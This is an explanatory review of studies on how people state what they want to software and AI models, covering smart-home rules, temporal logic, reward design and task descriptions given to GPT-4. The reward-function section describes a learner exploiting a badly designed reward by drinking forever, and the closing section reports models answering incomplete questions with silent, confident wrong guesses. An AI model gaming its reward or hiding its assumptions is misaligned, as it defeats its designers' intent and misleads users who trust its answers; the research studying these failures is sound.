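Guessing would give 50%, so "if" did not help people recognise states, and with "when" they recognised events less often than chance. Yet people asked to choose the more accurate of two instructions for an event picked "when" over "if" 63% of the time for "it rains" and 75% of the time for "it starts to rain". A designer who relied on the wording people preferred could therefore choose one that misleads them.

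The classification test used only the plain present tense. "When it rains" can describe a whole wet afternoon, so "when it starts to rain" might have worked much better. The study was also in Italian, and the English words may not have quite the same effect. In the published version of the experiment, *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible*, Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro (2025) emphasise that the verb matters as well as the conjunction.

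### Rules compared with properties

Better wording can't help someone who writes too few rules. Suppose you want a window to stay closed whenever it rains. A rule that closes it when rain starts is not enough, because a housemate may open it ten minutes later, so you need a second rule for that case. It might be easier to state what you want in one sentence and let software work out the rules. Such a statement, about what should always or never be true, is called a property.

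Zhang (2022), in *End-User Programming in Smart Homes with Trigger-Action Programs*, describes AutoTap, a system that lets users specify a property their smart home should have. The user picks a template, such as "[state] should never be active while [state]", and fills in the blanks from menus. AutoTap translates the result into formal logic, a notation that normally requires an expert, and generates rules that guarantee the property.

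The templates came from a survey of 71 owners of smart devices, who each wrote ten statements about how their devices should behave. Seven templates covered nearly all the statements. The survey had asked for things that should always or never be true, so this doesn't show that people naturally think in properties.

To test whether properties reduce errors, the researchers randomly assigned 78 people to write either rules or properties. After a tutorial, each person did seven tasks from a set of 14. In one task, a robot vacuum keeps getting stuck on a curtain drawstring that lies on the floor when the curtains are open. People writing rules needed two, one to close the curtains when the vacuum starts and another to stop the vacuum if somebody opens the curtains. Fewer than 5% wrote both. People writing properties only needed to say that the curtains should never be open while the vacuum is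 on, and over 55% got it right.

Properties had the higher success rate in all 14 tasks, and the difference was statistically significant in five. Each task had only about 20 answers in each form, so the study could easily have missed smaller differences in the other nine. If the two forms were equally good and the tasks were independent, properties would come out ahead in all 14 about once in 16,000 times. The same people did several tasks, so the true probability is higher, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

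How much properties helped depended on the task:

| Task | Rules needed | Properties needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the vacuum off the drawstring | 2 | 1 | Properties did far better |
| Keep a room from getting too hot | 1 | 1 | Similar |
| Delay vacuuming while guests are over | 2 | 2 | Most people failed with either |
| A task with more special cases | 6 | 2 | Everyone missed some |

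The advantage came mainly from tasks where one property replaced several rules and AutoTap covered cases that people tended to forget. AutoTap could not account for goals that users had not stated. In the task about guests, most people remembered to stop the vacuum but forgot that it should start again later, and AutoTap could not infer that they wanted clean floors afterwards.

People also made errors specific to properties. For the curtain task, a common wrong answer was that "the curtain is open" and "the Roomba is on" should *always* occur together. This has the opposite of the intended effect, because opening the curtains would start the vacuum.

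A property may also leave the choice of action to the software. AutoTap can satisfy the curtain property by closing the curtains or by stopping the vacuum. For each correct answer participants wrote, it generated about two possible programs on average, and in one case 27. Zhang proposes letting the user choose, or having AutoTap pick one at random because all of them satisfy the property, but a random pick would be fine only if the user has no preference.

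The software produced working rules for 157 of the 158 sets of correct properties that people had written. It can also detect contradictory properties, such as that the window should always be open and that it should never be open while the air conditioning is on. Reviewers at Bosch had missed nine of 31 inconsistencies between requirements.

The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of properties. The researchers had built AutoTap, and they based the tasks on wishes from a survey that asked for properties. They also gave three participants the benefit of the doubt about an ambiguous template, which they later reworded. Participants rated rules slightly easier to use than properties (an average of 70.4 versus 63.2 on a standard usability scale), but this difference could be due to chance.

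McCall and colleagues tested similar templates on 447 smart-home users. In some scenarios over 90% of participants wrote a suitable property, and in others nobody did, partly because some templates were confusingly worded. So properties can prevent many of the omissions people make with rules, but only when what the user wants fits a template they understand.

### Repairing a faulty rule

People rarely get complicated rules right the first time, so it matters whether they can fix them after something goes wrong. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, studied this with 30 people, who spent 84 hours in a simulated 3-D house. Each person had five tasks, in which the rules were almost right but occasionally went wrong, for example by opening a blind when it was dark outside. Participants walked around the house until they experienced the problem,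 then tried to correct the rules.

Ten of the 30 worked without any special tools, as people do with most real services. In four of the five tasks, at most two of the ten found a completely correct repair. The fifth task only required changing the time a light came on, and half of them managed it.

The most common obstacle was again the difference between events and states. The rules had the form "IF event, WHILE state, THEN action". A tutorial had explained each part, but people still misunderstood the parts in 21 of the 50 sessions without tools, and none of those sessions ended in a correct repair. One mistake was to add "WHILE the clock is 10pm" to an existing rule, expecting it to also act at 10 pm. This almost completely disabled the rule, because its original trigger would rarely occur at exactly that minute. Andrao's participants had recognised "while" as describing a state 95% of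 the time, but classifying a word in a single sentence is easier than using it to change how a program behaves.

In seven sessions, people misunderstood how separate rules interact. Some tried to stop the blind from opening at night by adding a rule to close it at 10 pm. That rule closes the blind once, and the original rule can still open it at 10:30.

Programming experience helped a little overall, but it also led some people to look for a feature the rules didn't have. In a task about a garage door that sometimes stayed open, seven people gave up because they wanted to use a loop, which repeats an instruction. Six of them had programmed before. The solution was a single new rule to close the door when the sensor stopped detecting anything.

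The other 20 participants used software that proposed repairs. Ten of them marked on a timeline when a device had acted wrongly or failed to act. For the other ten, the software inferred those moments from what people did by hand, such as closing a blind that had just opened. Compared with working without tools, the timeline led to significantly better repairs in three of the five tasks, and the automatic method did so in one.

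The timeline was especially useful when the fault was a missing rule, as with the garage door, because people could still point to the time when the door should have closed. The automatic method helped less there because the residents in the scenario were asleep or away and so did nothing by hand that would reveal the problem. But participants who marked the timeline spent an average of 11 minutes per task, compared with five for those without tools.

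Debugging tools may also help. Corno, De Russis and Monge Roffarello (2019), in *Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules*, built a tool that warns of possible problems and lets people step through their rules in a simulation. In an exploratory study with 15 users, it helped them find and understand problems that are hard to discover in existing services.

Users may not recognise a correct repair even when software suggests it. In the task with the blind, both versions of the repair software suggested the right change among others, but only five or six in ten people selected it.

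## Instructions in everyday language

Someone who describes a procedure in a paragraph can leave out a necessary part, such as the trigger for a rule, that a home automation service's form would require. Researchers studied such descriptions long before computers could act on them, by asking people who couldn't program to write instructions for other people.

### Instructions for a new clerk

Miller (1981), in *Natural language programming*, asked 14 college students with no computer experience to imagine that they worked in a personnel office and to write step-by-step instructions for someone else, such as a new clerk. One of the office's three files held pay, another held ages and employee numbers, and the third held job titles and ratings. The third file was in order of employee number, so a clerk who had only a name had to look up the number before finding a job title.

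Miller compared the instructions with complete solutions and counted the missing steps:

| Task | Files needed | Steps omitted (14 students) |
|---|---|---|
| List photographers rated "superior" | 1 | 1 |
| List people over 50 who earn more than $8 an hour | 2 | 1 |
| List people of 64 or more with at least 20 years' experience | 2 | 13 |
| List technicians earning $6 an hour or more, and unmarried people earning less | 3 | 54 |
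| Work out everyone's pay | 1 | 17 |
| Enter a new employee's details | 3 | 16 |

In the fourth task, students omitted an average of almost four steps each. They often forgot to tell the clerk how to get from the pay file to the job file. This task was the only one with two conditions joined by "or", but it was also the only search that needed all three files, so we can't tell how much of the difficulty came from the "or".

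The pay task needed only one file, yet students left out the step of finding the hourly wage or of multiplying it by the hours worked. Miller suggests they thought of working out pay as a single action that didn't need explaining. The students told him the problems were straightforward and required little explanation. Most began typing almost at once and changed very little afterwards, even though the instructions had stressed the need for detail.

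### Loops, exceptions and small words

Miller's students rarely told the clerk to go through a file record by record, as a programmer would with a loop. In the four search tasks, between 85% and 96% of their tests applied to a whole group at once, as in "make a list of all employees over 50". This differs from a loop only in style, because "all" already means the clerk should check everyone.

The students also never wrote what to do if a condition was false, or how to handle an exception, such as a missing record. Whether this matters depends on who reads the instructions. Miller showed about two dozen people an instruction to check whether a person is over 50 and then write down his name, and asked what they would do if the person was younger. Nearly all said that "of course" they would go on to the next person, because that is what one always does then.

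Readers could fill this gap from experience because it had only one sensible answer. There are at least three sensible ways to apply the shop owner's "20% off for members" to a jacket that is already on sale, and a reader relying on experience may choose the wrong one.

Readers of the students' instructions also had to work out what many of the words referred to. For 42% of the references to files, records and other data, the step itself didn't contain enough information to identify the data. In more than half of those cases, the previous step didn't provide enough either.

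People also tend to state the action first and the conditions later. Miller illustrates this with made-up instructions for packing Christmas decorations, which start with packing large red ones, twelve to a box, and exclude broken ones only in the last line. This works for someone who reads to the end before starting, but someone who carries out each line in turn may pack broken decorations before reaching the exception.

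In *Studying the Language and Structure in Non-Programmers' Solutions to Programming Problems* (2001), Pane, Ratanamahatana and Myers asked schoolchildren how a computer should run scenes from Pac-Man. The children mostly wrote rules about what should happen when something occurs, and they usually left repetition implied. They sometimes used "and" to join two conditions and sometimes to mean "and then".

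Everyday "and" can also make a group larger. A shop owner who wants to email "members and staff" means everyone in either group, but a filter that requires both would reach only the staff who are members. "Not" is ambiguous when it comes before "or". "Not on sale or new" could describe items that are neither on sale nor new, or items that are either full price or new.

### Describing a task to a stranger or to GPT-4

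In 1981, Miller thought that computers that could follow unrestricted everyday language were years away. Once such systems existed, Pickering, Williams and colleagues tested how well people could describe tasks to them (*How Humans Communicate Programming Tasks in Natural Language*, 2025).

In their first study, 242 people recruited online worked in pairs. One person, the sender, read a wordy story with a small computing task hidden in it. In one story, somebody with bad credit compares apartments by how many days late the rent can be. The task is to find the largest number in a list, or to report −1 if the list is empty. The sender had to rewrite the task more simply and without the story. The other person, the receiver, saw only the rewritten version.

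Both then answered the same four questions, each asking for the correct output for a given input. Two questions used ordinary inputs and two used edge cases, which are unusual inputs such as an empty list. Each pair did four of the twelve tasks. A short quiz identified 72 of the 242 participants as programmers.

The researchers also gave the senders' descriptions to six AI models: a 2023 version of GPT-4, early versions of Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and two sizes of Code Llama. Each model answered the questions directly and wrote a program, which the researchers ran on the same inputs.

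In a second study, 95 people described tasks only to GPT-4. These tasks were closer to everyday life, such as working out a bill with special offers. The researchers showed them mainly as pictures so that participants couldn't copy the wording.

| Correct answers | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Senders | 66% | 54% |
| Human receivers | 52% | – |
| GPT-4, answering directly | 60% | 40% |
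| GPT-4, writing a program | 46% | 18% |

The senders in the first study got a third of the answers wrong even though they had the full story in front of them, so many of the errors began before anyone wrote a description. For each additional question a sender answered correctly, the receiver tended to answer about 0.3 more questions correctly. Pickering and colleagues conclude that a person has to understand a task before anyone else, human or AI, can understand their description of it.

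GPT-4 did better than the human receivers when it answered directly. The paper makes the two look almost equal because it compares GPT-4 with an average of 58.9%, which includes the senders' scores.

### What the descriptions left out

To find out whether the models or the descriptions were at fault, the researchers examined 100 randomly chosen descriptions from each study. A description could fall into several of these categories:

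| Descriptions (out of 100) | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Contained everything needed | 45 | 22 |
| Contained none of the necessary information | 33 | 36 |
| Described a related but different task | 31 | 41 |
| Left an essential term undefined | 26 | 25 |
| Left the goal unclear | 2 | 23 |

In the first study, 43 of the 100 contained nothing that would help with the edge cases.

One task asked whether someone with a certain number of $1 and $5 bills could pay a bus fare exactly. Someone with six $1 bills and one $5 bill can pay a $4 fare, so the answer in that case is yes. One sender instead asked whether "you have the exact amount needed", which could mean that all the money must add up to $4. The researchers made much the same mistake in their own short summary of the task, which requires the bills to add up to the fare. By that rule, two of their four official answers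 would be wrong. The participants never saw the summary, so the mistake didn't affect the results, but it shows that even experts can easily describe a different task from the one they mean.

Unclear wording in the original task may also explain why senders did much worse at removing duplicates from a list of contestants' numbers than at most other tasks. For the list 9, 5, 3, 5, the official answer is 9, 3, because anyone who entered twice is disqualified. Many people would keep one of the 5s, as spreadsheet programs do when they remove duplicates.

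When a description in the first study was complete, GPT-4's programs gave an average of 3.5 correct answers out of four, about as many as the senders did. When a description contained none of the necessary information, the programs averaged 1.3. Some of those answers were probably correct by chance, since four of the twelve tasks had only two possible answers.

In the second study, by contrast, the main problem was the model. Even when the description was complete, GPT-4's programs averaged only 0.7 correct answers out of four, while the senders averaged 3.3. Current models would probably do far better, and they might also guess better when the goal is unclear. But if a description doesn't mention that members pay a different surcharge, even a perfect programmer can't know the amount.

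These figures don't measure how often people leave things out of requests for their own software. The senders were describing somebody else's problem for a fixed payment, and some may not have tried very hard; one description was little more than two rows of numbers. A shop owner asking for software knows the shop and cares about the result, but also has to think of the special cases, whereas the researchers told the senders what to do in them.

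### Whether experience, examples and questions helped

Programmers wrote somewhat better descriptions. Adjusting for how well the sender had understood the task, receivers answered 0.43 more of the four questions correctly when the sender was a programmer. Programmers also understood the tasks better to begin with, and the two advantages together come to roughly 0.57 questions, or 14 percentage points. Pickering and colleagues consider the benefit of experience real but "not overwhelming".

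The researchers are more hopeful about examples. In the first study, senders who saw worked examples answered an average of 0.6 more questions correctly themselves. But a third of the senders who were supposed to write their own examples never did, and receivers who got examples did not do significantly better.

In the second study, people had to fill in a separate box for examples before they could continue. GPT-4's programs then answered 0.42 more questions correctly, although its direct answers did not improve. But half of the non-programmers' descriptions in this group contained at least one incorrect example, compared with 38% of the programmers'. GPT-4 did worse when all the examples were wrong. This may be partly because people who misunderstood a task also described it badly, but a wrong example can itself mislead a model that would otherwise have followed the text.

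The researchers had expected the receiver's questions to help, but found no significant benefit. Some questions were useful, such as whether "even numbers" meant numbers divisible by two or digits that appeared an even number of times. Others were about the story rather than the task, such as whether there was enough wood glue to make a door.

GPT-4 asked for clarification on 81% of the descriptions, compared with 27% for people. It raised several points at once and sometimes asked silly questions, such as whether a customer had to pay for a free smoothie. Non-programmers, whose descriptions most needed improvement, responded to at least one point 70% of the time, compared with 98% for programmers.

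Pickering and colleagues conclude that people don't need programming experience to describe computing tasks, and that better interfaces could make up for much of the difference between non-programmers and programmers by encouraging programmers' habits, such as giving clear examples. The results support asking for examples, but someone also has to check that the examples are right. The researchers expect incomplete descriptions to remain a problem as models improve, because people generally struggle to describe tasks completely.

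### Missing information or the wrong words

Beginning programmers also have trouble describing tasks to AI models, as Nguyen and colleagues reported in *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024). This may be because students don't know the technical terms to use, or because they don't realise how much information to include. A list of terms could solve the first problem but not the second.

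Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested both explanations in *Substance Beats Style*. They varied the technical vocabulary to see whether wording caused prompts to fail. They also mapped how students had edited their prompts from one attempt to the next and which failures the students met.

The information in the prompt predicted success. Poor technical vocabulary often accompanied failure but did not cause it. Students who were stuck tended to make trivial edits, which can't help if the prompt lacks a necessary fact. To fix a request, a person therefore has to notice that the program is wrong and also work out what is missing from the request.

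Students' beliefs about the models may contribute. *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025) summarises research in which students tended to think that a model looked up keywords in a store of data. Someone who believes this might reasonably try a different word instead of adding a missing rule. Other studies it summarises found that novices misjudge what information a model can access and how much detail to give it.

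These students were solving set problems in programming courses, so their failure rates may not apply to other people or to newer models. The finding about missing information is more likely to hold, because it agrees with what Pickering and colleagues found in a different group.

In a later study, *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) used a total of 160 tasks to test whether 32 beginners understood code written by a model. Many had difficulty, so reading the code may not show beginners what their request left out.

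Fiannaca, Cai and Terry (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, asked 16 experienced professionals, rather than students, to write specifications for long pieces of work, both for a human colleague and for an AI. They gave the colleague a "compass", meaning the general intent, but approached the AI differently. The instructions people wrote for each other in older experiments may therefore not be typical of what they write for an AI.

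### Why speakers don't notice the gaps

Experiments on spoken language suggest that people often can't tell when a description is unclear, and so miss the chance to correct it before anyone acts on it.

Bernstein, Wilson and colleagues (2012) describe an experiment in which people tapped out songs and greatly overestimated how many of them listeners would recognise. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads, but the listeners heard only knocks.

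In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), the psychologists Keysar and Henly found a similar effect with sentences. Speakers read aloud sentences such as "Angela shot the man with the gun", in which either Angela or the man could have the gun. They tried to convey one meaning through their tone of voice, then judged whether the listener had understood. Schonwlad reports in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information* that there were 40 pairs and that the speakers knew the sentences were ambiguous.

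Listeners understood 61% of the sentences, but speakers thought they had understood 72%, according to the student newspaper Chicago Maroon. The errors were mostly in one direction. When the listener had misunderstood, the speaker believed they had understood 46% of the time. When the listener had understood, the speaker doubted it only 12% of the time. (Schonwlad describes the 46% as the share of apparent successes that were really failures, but only the reading given here produces the 72%.)

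One explanation is the "curse of knowledge", which means that people who know what a sentence means find it hard to imagine not knowing. Keysar and Henly tested this by playing the recordings to 37 other people who also knew the intended meaning. They estimated that listeners had understood 56% of the sentences, slightly below the actual figure. Knowing the meaning was not enough to cause overconfidence, which seems to depend on being the speaker.

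This suggests that a colleague who knows what you want, but didn't write the request, may be able to check its clarity better than you can. However, the experiment tested only ambiguous sentences, and a colleague might overlook the same special cases you did.

In a later experiment, listeners were even more overconfident than speakers. *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (2022) reports on 120 pairs of Mandarin speakers who sat back to back. One person in each pair said a phrase such as "What have you been up to?" and tried to convey one of four meanings, such as suspicion or curiosity. Listeners chose the right meaning 44% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Speakers thought they had succeeded 70% of the time, and listeners thought they had understood 85% of the time.

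In 61% of cases both people believed the message had been understood, and they were wrong in nearly half of those. Neither had any reason to ask a question, which may help explain why the human receivers in Pickering's study rarely asked for clarification, although they got almost half of their answers wrong.

The overconfidence persisted when American listeners who knew no Chinese heard the recordings. They chose the right meaning 35% of the time, while the speakers expected 50% and the listeners estimated 65%. Carter, Epley and colleagues also found, in *Closeness-communication bias*, that people overestimated how well they communicated more with a friend or spouse than with a stranger.

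All these experiments used phrases chosen for their ambiguity, so the rates of misunderstanding are probably higher than in ordinary speech. The listeners also couldn't ask questions, so the experiments were more like email than conversation. But conversation does not always prevent misunderstanding. In a hospital study by Chang and colleagues, interns handed over their patients to the next shift. For 60% of the patients, the incoming intern did not pick up what the outgoing one considered the most important information, yet both rated the handover highly.

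## Formal statements of intent written by experts

Some misunderstandings in the experiments on everyday instructions came from words with several meanings, such as "and". In a formal notation, each symbol has one meaning, and most people who use such notations are trained in them. If ambiguity and lack of training were the main problems, these people should rarely write something they don't mean.

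Temporal logic is a formal notation for what must hold over time. Engineers use it to check designs, and roboticists use it to plan a robot's movements. The properties that home users stated through AutoTap's templates became formulas of this kind. Linear temporal logic (LTL), a common version, treats time as a series of states. It adds four operators to "and", "or", "not" and "if … then":

| Formula | Meaning |
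|---|---|
| always *x* | *x* holds now and in every later state |
| eventually *x* | *x* holds at least once, now or later |
| next *x* | *x* holds in the next state |
| *x* until *y* | *y* holds at some point, and *x* holds in every state before that |

Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Eventually, Understanding*, give the example "not(cookie) until homework-done". When a parent says this to a child in English, the homework may never get done, and a child who neither works nor eats a cookie has obeyed. In LTL that child has broken the rule, because "until" requires the homework to be done at some point. The formula doesn't require the child to eat a cookie as soon as the homework is finished, but it can also be misread that way if readers take "*x* until *y*" to mean that *x* must stop when *y* begins.

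### Misconceptions about temporal logic

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the research for *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after two of them heard a roboticist make a mistake while explaining LTL to an audience that partly knew it. Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

The study first had 90 students write and answer questions, to find out which questions caused trouble. It then tested 57 students from the next year's class, 11 from the year after, and 29 researchers who had used linear temporal logic (LTL) before. Participants translated short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. Most of the questions were about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light.

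| Wrong answers | 57 students | 11 students | 29 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula into English | 23% | 24% | 15% |
| English into formula | 47% | 47% | 28% |

The most common error in writing formulas was omitting "always", which happened in 47 of the 285 formulas from the 57 students. "If red is on, blue is on" sounds like a permanent rule in English, but in LTL it applies only to the first state unless "always" comes before it. When reading formulas, half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 thought that "*x* until *y*" could be true even if *y* never happened, as did two of the researchers.

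When a formal language uses English words as symbols, people can read them with their everyday meanings. The software in the course called the "next" operator "after", and some students wrote formulas like "Red after (not Red)", as they would in English. The software accepted these formulas but gave them a different meaning. Greenman and colleagues renamed the operator "next_state", and the board responsible for Alloy, a related modelling language, agreed to a change that makes the software reject such formulas.

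The error rates are probably higher than for typical formulas, because the researchers chose questions that had revealed the most misconceptions. Some of the wrong answers were reasonable readings of unclear English. "Blue will turn on" could mean that blue is on at some point or that it switches from off to on, and 18 formulas from the 57 students followed a reading the researchers hadn't intended. But the 11 later students got 47% of their formulas wrong, and none of their errors were of this kind.

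More specialised experts make these errors too. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later tested 24 people through a research symposium on temporal logic (*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*). These participants got 34% of their formulas wrong, compared with 63% to 66% for students new to LTL. Two classes that had just studied the subject got 21% and 25% wrong. The groups answered different sets of questions and the symposium participants may have rushed, so the lower rates don't show that the students knew more. Across the two studies, expertise seems to have roughly halved the error rate, which is similar to its effect in the research Panko cites on other kinds of work.

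### Judging whether a specification ensures the intended behaviour

Someone also has to check that a finished specification will produce what people want. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested how well people do this with specifications in signal temporal logic (STL), which can express measurements and time limits. Of the 62 participants, 13 were familiar with formal methods, the use of mathematical logic to specify and check systems.

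Participants saw the starting positions in a game of capture the flag and a specification for the robots on the blue team. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some could lose, or whether no plan could meet it. Each person judged 30 cases.

On average, participants got 45% of the answers right. Guessing at random among the three possible answers would score 33%, but answering "valid" every time would score about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid.

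The specifications appeared as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the text, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats. Siu told MIT News (2023) that accuracy was around 45% "regardless of the presentation type". Unfamiliar symbols are therefore unlikely to be the main difficulty.

Expertise helped only a little. The correlation between familiarity with formal methods and the score was 0.28 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The 13 people who knew formal methods were very confident, and about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

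Participants usually recognised a valid specification, but they also approved many that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A specification is valid only if it rules out every losing plan, so finding one winning plan doesn't show that it is valid.

Siu and colleagues also summarise older research on Z, another formal notation. Rick Vinter and others found that computer scientists trained in Z sometimes relied on habits from everyday language, especially when a specification mentioned real objects. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. In a study by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, students on a specification course correctly identified 89% of the symbols but correctly interpreted only 63% of incomplete operations.

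In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's judgement by having them work through examples. Each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications in a similar game. Two groups had to draw paths for the robot before answering. They needed three winning paths that met the specification to call it valid, or one losing path that met it to call it invalid. For one of these groups, software checked whether each path met the specification.

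| Group | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No drawing required | 62% |
| Drew paths, without feedback | 66% |
| Drew paths, with feedback | 67% |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, although drawing roughly doubled the time people spent. The scores can't be compared with the earlier 45%, because with only two possible answers, guessing would give 50%.

Some people also rejected faulty specifications for the wrong reason. Those who rejected a faulty specification were less likely than those who approved it to have drawn paths that met it, so some had rejected it because of a losing path that it didn't allow.

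One participant used a more promising method, imagining a robot trying to get caught and asking whether the rules would stop it. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people who look for loopholes professionally, such as lawyers and compliance officers.

Both experiments came from the same laboratory and used artificial games, and few of the participants were experts. The researchers also made the task easier by telling everyone exactly what the robot was supposed to achieve.

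### Reward functions

A goal can also be expressed in numbers. In reinforcement learning, an AI system tries different actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and learns to make the total as large as possible. The rule that assigns the rewards, called the reward function, defines the system's goal.

For years, experts mostly wrote reward functions by hand and adjusted them until the system behaved well. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten publications on self-driving cars. For eight of them, the researchers described how they had designed the reward, and in all eight cases they had used trial and error. Only one of the ten publications fully described the problem the system was given.

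*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which 30 people each designed a reward function for a simple task. The participants were one postdoctoral researcher, 22 graduate students and seven advanced undergraduates, all of whom had used or studied reinforcement learning. They had an hour to train a simulated creature on a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The goal was to keep the creature from being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty.

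Participants had to choose four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The table shows a reward function that states the goal exactly, next to one that a participant submitted:

| State | Exact goal | Participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

The participant's numbers look sensible as a ranking, since being neither hungry nor thirsty is best and being both is worst, but the best strategy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever. The creature earns 0.3 for standing there without eating. If it leaves to look for food, it may become thirsty on the way and lose a point at every step.

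Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) submitted a reward function that encoded the wrong goal in at least one layout of the grid. Twenty-five of the 30 reward functions worked when the food and water were close together, but only 14 worked when they were as far apart as possible. The layout changed at random each time a participant trained a new creature, and people tried only about four reward functions on average, so some may never have seen theirs fail.

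Booth and colleagues think the main cause was that people used the reward to rate how good each state was. Of the participants, 83% said something to this effect, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. The participants knew what they wanted and wrote it in an exact notation, but misunderstood how the system would use the numbers. People who wrote home automation rules had a similar problem with events and states.

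The study also found that people overfitted their rewards, meaning that they tuned them to one learning method at the expense of others. Of the 22 participants who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest layout, 15 (68%) did this. Each had rejected a reward function that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard learning methods. Overfitting differs from stating the wrong goal, because a reward can describe the task correctly and still be hard for a particular method to learn from.

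The 53% comes from one artificial task, and seven of the "experts" were undergraduates. Participants could win a bonus for training one of the best creatures, so they had a reason to choose numbers that helped their creature learn quickly instead of numbers that represented the goal. Still, 97% of participants chose something more complicated than the exact goal, even though everyone could have used it and all the available learning methods could learn from it.

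The study is now mainly a record of how people designed rewards by hand. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) had already proposed a way to allow for such mistakes. The system treats the reward function as evidence of what the designer wants in the situations they had in mind, and acts cautiously in new ones.

Later work tries to detect bad reward functions or to spare people from writing reward functions by hand. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a measure of how well a reward function matches a person's preferences between behaviours, but warns that the measure may mislead if the stated preferences are wrong. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends this approach from tuning rewards to learning them. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) cites several systems that use language models to write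 reward functions. A person using one of these systems no longer has to choose the numbers in the reward function, but still has to describe the goal.

### What a computer can check

Defenders of formal notation can reply that people don't have to find the errors by reading. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) argues that a formal specification's precise meaning lets people analyse its correctness rigorously, which is much harder with ambiguous English. A computer can test whether a set of formulas contradicts itself and whether another statement follows from it.

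Contradictions are the easiest errors to catch because software can detect them without any information about what the writer intended. In the later study by Greenman and colleagues, participants had to specify that a blue light starts on and then alternates between off and on. Two people wrote "always (blue and next (not blue))", which is impossible because it requires the light to be on in every state and also off in the next one.

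A formula that allows too much is harder to catch. To express "red is on exactly once", 14 people in the same study wrote:

eventually (red and next (always (not red)))

This formula requires red to turn off for good at some point, but it lets red flash ten times before that. A check for contradictions would pass it, because it contains none. A correct version is "(not red) until (red and next (always (not red)))", which also requires the light to stay off before it first turns red.

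*Right or Wrong* (2024) found that novices got only 37% of formulas right in the type of logic they handled best, and that their temporal logic formulas were often too permissive.

Even specialists can misjudge whether a formula is contradictory. In their 2022 paper, Greenman and colleagues describe "(always red) until (not red)" as impossible to satisfy. Under their definition of "until", the formula is true whenever red is off at the start, because no earlier state exists in which "always red" has to hold. A contradiction check would therefore accept the formula, although it is almost certainly not what the student meant.

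Checking consequences can expose more errors, but someone has to choose which consequences to check:

| Error | Example | What a computer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Blue must be both on and off | Find it unaided |
| Too permissive | Red may flash before its last appearance | Show that this is allowed, if someone asks or recognises the example as wrong |
| Wrong value | A 20% discount instead of 25% | Calculate the price, which a person must recognise as wrong |
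| Omission | No rule for refunds | Show what happens after a return, if the specification covers returns at all |

Checking a program against the formula doesn't solve this problem. Greenman and colleagues point out that both may be wrong in the same way, and the program would then pass the check.

A computer can help more by showing people what their formula allows. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) used a tool that generates examples from a formula, so that whoever wrote it can compare the examples with what they meant and revise the formula. The paper's authors found the tool useful even though they had backgrounds in logic.

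*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) proposes a method for people who can't write temporal logic. They answer questions about behaviour, and the software works out the formula from their answers. For the red light, the software could show one sequence with a single flash and another with two, and ask which is acceptable.

This approach is promising because people seem to judge examples better than they write formulas. The symposium participants made errors in 8% of their judgements about whether a sequence of lights matched a formula, and in 34% of the formulas they wrote. Hurley's participants gained little from examples, but they had to think of them themselves, and many never found the one that mattered.

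The method assumes that the user knows the intended behaviour but can't write it formally. The shop owner, however, hasn't decided on a rule for refunds. A question about a returned shirt might lead them to decide on one, but the software can generate that question only if its set of events includes returns.

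## How AI models respond to requests that leave things out

An AI model has learned from text about many shops, so it could ask about refunds even if nobody listed returns as a possible event, but it may not. An underspecified request leaves open a choice that matters to the person who made it. The model can ask about that choice, guess correctly, or guess wrongly without saying so. A silent wrong guess is the worst outcome for the shop owner, who gets a working checkout and no sign that anything is missing.

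### Whether models ask or guess

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave five models 142 factual questions, each both complete and with its subject removed. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models, which anyone can download, were Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B and Nemotron 3 Super.

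| Response | Complete question | Subject removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Asked for clarification or declined | 1.7% | 33.7% |

Each of the five models asked for clarification on between 31.7% and 35.9% of the incomplete questions. When they answered, the share of wrong answers rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing context or said which subject the model had assumed. Wrong guesses contained phrases such as "I think" about as often as other wrong answers did, so a reader could not have spotted them by tone.

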